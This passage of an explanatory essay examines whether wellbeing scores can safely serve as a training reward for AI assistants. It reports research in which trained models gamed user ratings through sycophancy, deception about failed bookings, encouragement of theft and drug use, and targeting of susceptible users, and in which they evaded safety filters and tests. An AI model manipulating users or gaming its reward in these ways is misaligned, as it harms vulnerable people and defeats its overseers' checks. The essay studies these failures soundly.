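A weekly wellbeing questionnaire fits this pattern. Tomas's θ includes his idea of a normal social life, and the assistant can change what he will count as a 6 next week.

The paper's example is a user called Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first time the system shows him one, the reward is −100, because Bob scores it by his original preferences. Seeing it converts him, and he scores each later one +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and 100 after three, and it keeps growing. If training adds up reward over more than two steps, the policy with the highest total always converts him.

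Carroll and colleagues define a system as having influenced someone if the person's preferences, θ, develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. A reward creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person in this sense.

They also prove a general result for a simple case with two cognitive states, where the user can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward in the second state can exceed the best average available in the first, influencing the user to switch is optimal when training counts rewards far enough into the future. If the reward is the weekly score itself, Tomas's numbers meet this condition, because 6 is more than 5.5. Real people's standards can drift back, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but an assistant that talks to someone every day can keep repeating the comparison.

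The training horizon, or how far ahead rewards are counted, affects which kinds of influence raise the score. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many conversations, but it leaves quick tricks such as clickbait, which wins a click now and loses trust later. A longer horizon accounts for such later harm, provided it eventually affects the reward. Asking users about their wellbeing a month later would penalise a lift in mood that fades by the morning, but it would also give the assistant a month to lower their standards.

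*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines the same problem by looking at the process that produces the reward. That process usually includes a program that computes the reward, the information the program receives and often a way for people to correct it. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on any of these. A game-playing system might exploit a bug to rewrite its own score, or a system that learns from human feedback might influence that feedback.

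The user is part of the process that produces a wellbeing score. Tomas turns the facts of his life into a number, so an assistant that lowers his standards is doing something like rewriting the program that computes a reward, and one that steers his attention to pleasant topics is doing something like feeding that program selected information. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, which they define as exploiting a badly designed reward without interfering with it. Lowering his standards and steering his attention both count as gaming in the broader sense of raising a score without improving what it measures.

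The assistant can do all this without having a plan or representing Tomas's standards. If slightly higher scores tend to follow replies that happen to mention lonelier newcomers, training gradually turns such remarks into a habit. Everitt and colleagues call tampering an "instrumental goal", but they define the term causally, to mean that the system can bring about an event that increases its reward. They allow that a system might exploit this without advanced causal reasoning.

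The assistant can learn to make such comparisons without experimenting on people during training, because a reward model trained on old conversations will reward them if higher scores tended to follow. Everitt and colleagues analysed systems that learn while in use, and expect many of their results to apply in some form to systems that learn from data collected earlier.

Gaming the score would often be easier than helping the person. If the assistant suggests ringing an old friend, Tomas has to make the call, the friend has to be free, and the benefit may take weeks to show up in the questionnaire. Mentioning that other newcomers are lonelier than he is can raise his score without anyone having to act. Such a remark also takes only a few words, so the usual penalty for drifting from the original model may barely discourage it.

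But training favours easy tricks only if they raise the score enough. If comparisons with lonelier people raised scores by 0.1 rather than 1.0, training would favour the evenings with friends. The theory doesn't establish whether such tricks work well enough, and Everitt and colleagues say that the diagrams they use can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models learn such tricks in practice, and researchers have so far run them mostly with simulated users.

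### Good therapy also changes standards

Changing someone's standards can help them. Leila, a student, sees anything below top marks as failure and rates her life at 4. Over several months, a therapist helps her judge herself as she would judge a friend, and her rating rises to 6 though her marks haven't changed. The therapist isn't gaming the score. Verdam and colleagues point out that psychological treatments often change patients' frames of reference on purpose, so response shift can be one of their benefits. Some people with life-threatening illnesses report that their quality of life is stable or improving, and it would be presumptuous to call all of them mistaken.

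A serious objection to the worked example is that life satisfaction is a person's own judgement by their own standards, so there may be no "real" amount of it that stays the same when those standards change. Perhaps Tomas is more satisfied at 6, and it was wrong to count his gain as zero. To defend the example, one has to argue that something besides his satisfaction matters, such as whether he has friends or whether it is true that most newcomers are lonelier.

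The mathematics can't determine whether influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues show this by keeping every number in Bob's case and changing only the story. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with a therapy that Bob dislikes at first and later values, the influence seems desirable, and few people would object. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid some of the best things an assistant could do. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight possible training objectives and find that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

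Despite this objection, a good therapist still differs from a wellbeing reward, because a therapist sometimes needs to change a person's standards in ways that lower the score. A woman used to her partner's contempt may need to expect more, and for a while she will be less satisfied with her life. Someone who learns that poor sleep can be part of depression may report more symptoms than before. Howard's participants had worse ratings after a useful programme. A reward based on the score reinforces only changes that raise it, so even if each change were defensible on its own, users' standards would tend to drift towards whatever produces high scores.

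That argument is about the general tendency, and a developer also needs to judge particular habits. Several tests could help, though each has gaps.

A first test is whether the effect would survive if the user knew how it came about. Leila's therapist can explain the whole method to her, and her new standard will probably hold. Tomas might feel differently if he learned that the assistant mentions lonelier people because this raises his score. But some bad influence also survives disclosure. Once Bob believes the conspiracies, he may be glad that someone showed them to him. The test is also limited because the developer can't disclose a habit that nobody has noticed.

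Endorsement is hard to apply as a test because the answer depends on when the person is asked. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the result. If asked beforehand, she would have rejected this outcome. But asking beforehand would fail Charlie, who starts out endorsing his own unhealthy patterns of thought and would give a low rating to a therapy chatbot that questioned them. Requiring approval both before and after would protect Alice but rule out a good deal of useful therapy.

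Checking whether a score persists is a good way to detect effects of mood and context. If a user's score drops back a day after the conversations stop, the assistant probably hadn't changed much in their life. However, lowered standards can last as long as wiser ones, so this check can't distinguish Tomas's case from Leila's. It would also undervalue comfort, since an hour of company may do a widower good even if the effect is gone by morning.

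The most informative test is probably whether other evidence supports the score. If Tomas sees more people, sleeps better and seems happier to his sister, his 6 is easier to believe. In Howard's study, interviews showed that something was wrong with the ratings. But answers to other questionnaires may reflect the same changed standard, and a real benefit may not show in outward facts. A patient who has come to accept an incurable illness may look no better on medical tests, and the main evidence of the change may be the kind of self-report that an assistant could have learned to raise.

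## What happened when models were trained on user approval?

Language models trained on approval ratings have learned to game them, both in experiments and in products that millions of people use. These cases are the closest evidence on whether models exploit a reward they can influence, such as a wellbeing score. But users usually rate a reply within seconds, so flattery and false reassurance can raise the rating directly. Users may report their wellbeing weeks later, when the flattery has worn off and bad advice has begun to have consequences.

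### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training, and trained it on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played these users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Because companies mostly receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and they repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

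The conversations covered four settings and had only one or two assistant replies each. They began from about 128,000 situations that a third model had written. The last column below is an assessment of how far each result carries over, which the experiment did not test.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned | Would a wellbeing score reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user wants to give in to a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | Perhaps on the same evening, but less so once the consequences arrive |
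| Booking: a booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | No mention of the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it | Only until the user finds out that there is no ticket |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks | Yes, for as long as the enjoyment lasts |
| Politics: a user's question hints at a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Probably only a little |

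In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who spends much of her salary on scratch cards is thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings," it adds. She might well feel relieved that evening and report a better mood. A month later she might have lost her job. A low life-satisfaction score would then count against the advice, but only if training could trace the score back to this conversation.

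The advice setting is the closest to a wellbeing reward, because the rating depends partly on what the user did and how it felt. In one example, a user wonders whether to try online bingo. Williams and colleagues built the simulation so that the harmful choice led to a good experience, which could raise the user's later ratings, though they call this unrealistic as a general rule. But a first bet or a first cigarette can be pleasant, and a mood rating collected an hour later would reflect that pleasure but not the habit that followed.

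The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This is surprising because the original model almost always behaved acceptably outside the advice setting, and harmful replies could arise for training to reinforce only through random variation in what the model wrote. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All of the models tested are small by current standards, so the experiment is best read as evidence that the problem can arise. It doesn't show how often a current assistant would develop it.

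Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, although its training had never used written reasoning. A developer therefore can't take an assistant's stated concern for wellbeing as evidence that the training has worked. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it doesn't establish an intention to manipulate.

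### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with their drinking would not reward it for telling them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Those whose profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rated harmful encouragement highly, while those whose profiles suggested they made their own decisions did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else appropriately.

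It is easy to see why training would favour this. Suppose that encouraging a gambler raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everybody lowers the average rating by 3.86 points. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.06. The targeted policy earns the most reward, and a developer who looked only at average ratings would hardly notice it. (These numbers are invented.)

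The model also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles did not describe them as "gullible". In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced that word with other cues. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the rest. Targeting can therefore be inaccurate and harm people whose own ratings would never have encouraged the behaviour.

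A wellbeing reward would create the same incentive if some users' scores rose after replies that were bad for them, which seems likely for at least a few people. Someone who drinks to calm his nerves may report less anxiety after an assistant tells him he has earned a drink. A reward model that reads the conversation could also pick up on the cues that distinguish him from other users. The number of people whose scores respond this way is unknown. The researchers chose the 2% used in the experiment, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate.

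### Safety tests and filters

Standard tests may not catch such behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues used them to check their trained models for toxicity and for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether its comments on a poem or an argument become kinder when the user claims to like it. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and the one that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference.

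This result should carry over to wellbeing rewards almost unchanged, because the weakness is in the tests. Quiz questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful replies. To find those replies, a developer would need to examine conversations like those in training, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

The researchers then tried to prevent the problem, first by mixing in examples from established safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, but scores on the standard tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was.

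Filtering worked better in some settings. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. No version of the filter was best in every setting, including one with a written set of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the filtering model had access to the failed booking and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception.

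The filter missed subtle steering in the booking and advice settings. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, and the remaining ones were borderline at worst. The assistant could still learn harmful behavior from them, apparently because a small push in a bad direction was enough when repeated over many rounds.

Meta had a related problem with feedback from real users. Its model for predicting heart reactions sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they gave up major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward instead. The model also seemed poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

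Filtering would probably be even harder for wellbeing scores. A second model can recognise advice to steal medication, but a filter that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to remove a remark that most newcomers to a city are lonely, because any harm it does comes only through repetition.

### How real users differ

The main limitation of these experiments is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models to collect ratings would be costly and might be unethical. Some of the simulations were also artificial; for example, the booking tool failed every time. The researchers reply that their argument requires only a small fraction of users to reward harmful replies, since a model can learn to identify those users. This is a good argument that targeting could happen, but it doesn't show how common or serious it would be.

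A second limitation, which matters more for wellbeing scores, is that the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to influence someone gradually over weeks, as a monthly life-satisfaction score might encourage. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two exchanges. They expect better training methods to make gradual influence more effective, but they did not demonstrate this.

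No one seems to have published a direct replication with real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower in that setting, but evaluators asked to check an answer should be harder to fool than users who want to hear it.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. They had used those earlier ratings to train two versions of a small open model, one that learned from everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each individual. Each participant talked to both versions, the original model and a version that received a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which. They did this for four topics,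 including their own emotional wellbeing.

Participants rated the individually adapted model 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Another language model scored the conversations for style on a scale from 1 to 10. The two models trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for giving specific replies. Participants preferred all three traits, even after the researchers adjusted for reply length.

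| Trait | Change after training on ratings | Gain in users' rating per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific replies | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. It is only a rough guide, because the associations may not be causal, but it suggests that real people's ratings rewarded something useful more than flattery, and that training produced some of each. These changes are much milder than encouraging theft. However, Kirk and colleagues trained once on old ratings, whereas Williams and colleagues kept collecting new ratings of the updated model, which gives a model more opportunity to learn what earns high ratings.

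People preferred the trained models about as strongly for emotional wellbeing as for the other topics, although the training data had not included that topic. A style learned from approval in ordinary conversations can therefore spread to the conversations where a wellbeing reward would matter most. The study measured which model people liked, but not whether they felt better afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's background and stated values. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the humans did. But when they held their own conversations, their favourite matched the real person's in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did but valued friendliness less. This supports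 using simulations to find broad tendencies, such as a preference for agreement, but calls for caution in predicting how particular users will react, which the targeting experiment depended on.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

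The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't report a test in either account that isolates the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much of the problem they caused.

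OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to justify its release. Using the same wellbeing questionnaire both to train a model and to check it before release would repeat this mistake.

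A wellbeing reward might have discouraged some of this behaviour. A man whose assistant feeds his anger at his sister may approve of every reply and still report a worse mood. The reward might have done less to discourage praise for a bad business plan, because such praise can feel good for months. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But neither of its accounts gives evidence that this change would have prevented the problem.

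Meta's social chatbot team also found thumbs-up ratings unsafe to optimise directly. Nie and colleagues report that people tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. A model trained to predict the ratings therefore scored wordy answers higher than questions. It could also take shortcuts by relying on which topics usually get good ratings or on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

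The last shortcut could be a bigger problem for wellbeing scores. How a user felt before a reply probably predicts their next questionnaire score far better than the reply does, so a reward model could predict the scores quite accurately while learning very little about which replies help.

### When users approve of losing their own judgement

A study of another deployed assistant shows what users approve of, but not what training on that approval would do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or take over personal decisions and actions. For example, Claude might confirm that a user is under surveillance, declare a partner toxic or write a break-up message that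 the user sends unchanged.

Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance, so an assistant could produce such conversations by doing what it was asked.

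In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. When the transcript suggested that the harm had actually occurred, approval fell well below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, but stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

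This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers identified many of the harmful actions by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message, and people who express regret in a conversation will tend to rate it badly. Likewise, a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" is expressing gratitude as well as a new belief, and will tend to rate the conversation well. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and people who leave them may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, if users noticed and disliked having their judgement undermined, we would expect them to rate these conversations lower, but they rated them higher.

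The result also doesn't show that Anthropic's own training encourages disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering ones. Claude wrote 32 replies to each conversation. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest neither reduced the share that were disempowering nor raised it substantially. A reward model trained for other goals can apparently offset some of the incentive created by users' immediate approval, though this one did not actively discourage disempowering replies.

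Wellbeing scores would differ from approval ratings in these cases. A person who regrets sending a message may have a bad week, which a later questionnaire could record. The effect of false beliefs on the scores is less predictable. In some of the severe conversations, Claude agreed with users that they were victims of organised stalking, and in others that they were prophets or divine beings. Users who believe they are being stalked will probably report feeling worse, so a wellbeing reward would tend to discourage the first kind of reply. But a user convinced of a divine mission may report being very satisfied with life, so the same reward could encourage the second.

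## Does feeling better after a chat predict being better off later?

Feeling better after a chat almost certainly does predict being better off later in one sense, because cheerful people tend to give high scores both after a chat and three months later. But training selects among ways of replying rather than among people, so a same-day score works as a reward only if the replies that raise it also leave users better off later. To test this, researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of conversation and question them both straight afterwards and weeks later. In two large experiments from 2025, the difference that appeared straight after a conversation did not show up in later wellbeing.

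### Four weeks with a friendlier model

In a study before PRISM-X, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used different versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Some versions sought a relationship with the user by joking, expressing feelings, claiming experiences of their own and showing personal interest, while others avoided one and were cold and formal.

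The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations as it wrote. A multiplier, λ, set the direction and strength of the effect. The model's replies were most relationship-seeking at +1, normal at 0 and most distant at −1. Participants couldn't undo the effect by asking the chatbot to be friendlier, as they often can when a developer sets a chatbot's manner through written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

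People in the emotional conversations rated their mood before and after each chat. After adjusting for mood beforehand, mood after a chat was about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. This lift shrank over time, as mood after a chat with relationship-seeking models fell by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. The fall with relationship-avoiding models was a third as large and not statistically significant.

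Participants also completed standard questionnaires before and after the month, including the WHO-5 and scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but small effects. A developer who rewarded mood after each chat would have favoured the relationship-seeking models, even though the questionnaire results after four weeks gave no clear reason to.

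The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who had discussed policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues used a second study, in which 1,506 other people had one session and then no contact with the chatbot for a month. Compared with this group, people who discussed policy for a month had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations higher, and people who discussed their feelings were about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that people who discussed their feelings missed a benefit they might have had from talking about something else. This is tentative, because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and it isn't obvious why discussing policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health.

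### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after every chat how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

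People's preference for the relationship-seeking models faded. In the first session, they rated these models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, as ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking models and risen for the others. People never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

By contrast, separation distress, a sign of attachment, averaged 6 points higher over the month with relationship-seeking models. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster the more the model sought a relationship. People also felt better understood by relationship-seeking models, by 10 points, although this feeling weakened over the weeks. They relied on these models a little more and were slightly more comfortable telling them personal things. At the end of the month, they rated their likelihood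 of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had talked to relationship-avoiding models. A single session had no such effect on this rating a month later.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. Among people who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% stayed, and their odds of staying were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But on average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

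Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference rose to one more for every 11 people when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to policy conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

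"Dependency" is a strong word for this group. People were sorted only by the direction of change, so the group includes those whose liking barely fell. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and a person can be sad that something is ending without craving it. Excitement also fades in good friendships while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that friendships normally bring growing understanding and better health, whereas their participants felt less understood over time and were no healthier.

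Even on the milder interpretation, people can want to return to an assistant that isn't improving their wellbeing. The wellbeing scores did not reflect this attachment. A reward based on mood would have encouraged it, and one based on the four-week questionnaires would not have penalised it.

These effects occurred at ordinary levels of relationship-seeking. Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate level, around λ = 0.5, and the strongest level put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour, the median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28.

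### Advice that people follow

A same-day score would also have misled a developer in the other experiment, but in a different way. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Participants completed wellbeing questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last one.

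Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined wellbeing measure than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero. An assistant trained to maximize the first score would have learned to steer people away from their problems and toward their hobbies.

Participants also gave the first score before acting on the advice. At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it. Much of an assistant's effect on a person, good or bad, may therefore come after a same-day questionnaire.

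In this case, the later score showed no benefit either. People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but people who followed advice about hobbies also improved, by 0.17. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than no conversation at all. Each person had only one conversation, and a second model blocked the few replies it classified as harmful. Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether an average near zero hid people who got much worse. Between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or worsened markedly, at similar rates in every condition.

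Giving GPT-4o the person's questionnaire answers and background details did help at the follow-up. Wellbeing two to three weeks later was 0.05 higher than without that information, though still no higher than in the hobby group. Later scores can therefore differ measurably between assistants, at least in a trial of this size.

### Gains that lasted longer

Some chatbots are designed to raise users' wellbeing scores. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four from a Stanford project on 2,922 people. Each chatbot led the user through an exercise from psychological research: savouring a good experience, expressing gratitude to someone, reflecting on what gives life meaning, or retelling one's life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved mood, life satisfaction and meaning in life, and reduced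 anxiety and depressed mood. They also made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had previously been unwilling.

Schöne and colleagues describe these gains as short-term and say they don't extend to all emotional support from AI. People's circumstances can't have changed much during a chat, so the higher life satisfaction must reflect a better mood or a new way of judging the same life. Either could be good for people, but only a later measurement would show whether it lasts.

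A smaller trial did measure participants again later. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) had half of its 254 participants talk for about 20 minutes with a chatbot built on Claude, while the rest only filled in surveys. The chatbot looked for a belief such as "I'll never find love again", examined the evidence for it and helped the user imagine other explanations.

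After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about 36 days, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3, and the difference was 0.26. The chatbot group had kept its improvement, and the gap narrowed because the control group improved further. The conversation may therefore have brought recovery forward by a few weeks. A score taken a year later might miss this benefit entirely, even though a few weeks of reduced distress is valuable.

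The evidence has weaknesses. A survey is a weak comparison, a third of participants missed the seven-day questionnaire, and the later follow-up wasn't in the original plan. Menzel and colleagues also describe this kind of work as uncomfortable by design, because it challenges beliefs instead of agreeing with them. They didn't measure distress straight after the session, so users may have felt worse that evening and better a week later.

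In other trials, benefits took time to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app whose chatbot suggests activities, such as complimenting a friend, in a trial of 486 American students. Positive mood among students given the app was 0.23 standard deviations higher than in a waiting-list group after four weeks and 0.33 higher after six. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster, but depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app and a third holds shares in it. The trial ended while students still had the app, so it can't show what would happen once they stopped using it.

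Time away from AI can have delayed effects too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for a period were less lonely both at the end of it and two weeks later. Differences in their sense of competence and autonomy appeared only at the later measurement.

Mood and loneliness can also respond differently to the same conversations. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. A sycophantic assistant may even do harm. Stanford's *AI and Emotional Well-Being* reports that using one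 for three weeks lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, although it made them feel supported right away.

The longest follow-ups last about a year and are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, 439 of whom were reached again after an average of 12 months. People whose heavy or personal use continued had slightly lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their initial wellbeing, and spent less time with other people. Unhappy people may also turn to chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on another 12-month study that suggests influence in both directions.

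### Hedonic adaptation

One reason gains fade is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of wellbeing to drift back towards its earlier level after a change for better or worse. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* reports that the effects of events such as a new job, childbirth or divorce on happiness usually disappear within a few months or a year.

Early versions of adaptation theory held that everyone has a set point of happiness to which they inevitably return. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes how Diener, Lucas and others revised this after finding that some changes in happiness are large and lasting. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes research by Diener and colleagues in which people adapted completely to marriage, but many had not fully adapted to unemployment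 or severe disability after many years.

People may also adapt to exercises meant to make them happier. According to *Moderators of wellbeing interventions*, this is more likely when the exercises are similar from week to week, and people seem to adapt faster to improvements than to setbacks. If an assistant offers the same warm reassurance every evening, the benefit could therefore shrink over time, much as the mood lift did in Kirk's experiment.

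People get used to improvements in their lives, which is an obvious argument against same-day scores but also complicates late ones. Suppose an assistant helps Rosa find a job she enjoys much more than her old one. Her life satisfaction rises by 1 point, then falls steadily back to its old level over the next twelve months. Based on a questionnaire in the first week, the assistant would get credit for nearly 1 point. Based on one after a year, it would get none, even though her average gain over the year was half a point. If the assistant had instead saved her from long-term unemployment, the benefit would probably still show after a year.

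Training on a late score therefore favours preventing lasting harm over providing pleasures that fade. That priority may be reasonable, but a developer who picks a twelve-month questionnaire because it seems more objective adopts it without deciding to. Asking several times and averaging the answers would count some of the benefit of Rosa's job, but fewer people would complete all the questionnaires.

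### Choosing when to ask

A developer who wants to use wellbeing scores as a reward therefore has to choose between same-day scores and scores collected months later. Same-day scores are plentiful and arrive soon after the replies that may have affected them, but they can favour the wrong replies. The later scores are closer to what the developer cares about but provide very little information about the effect of any particular reply.

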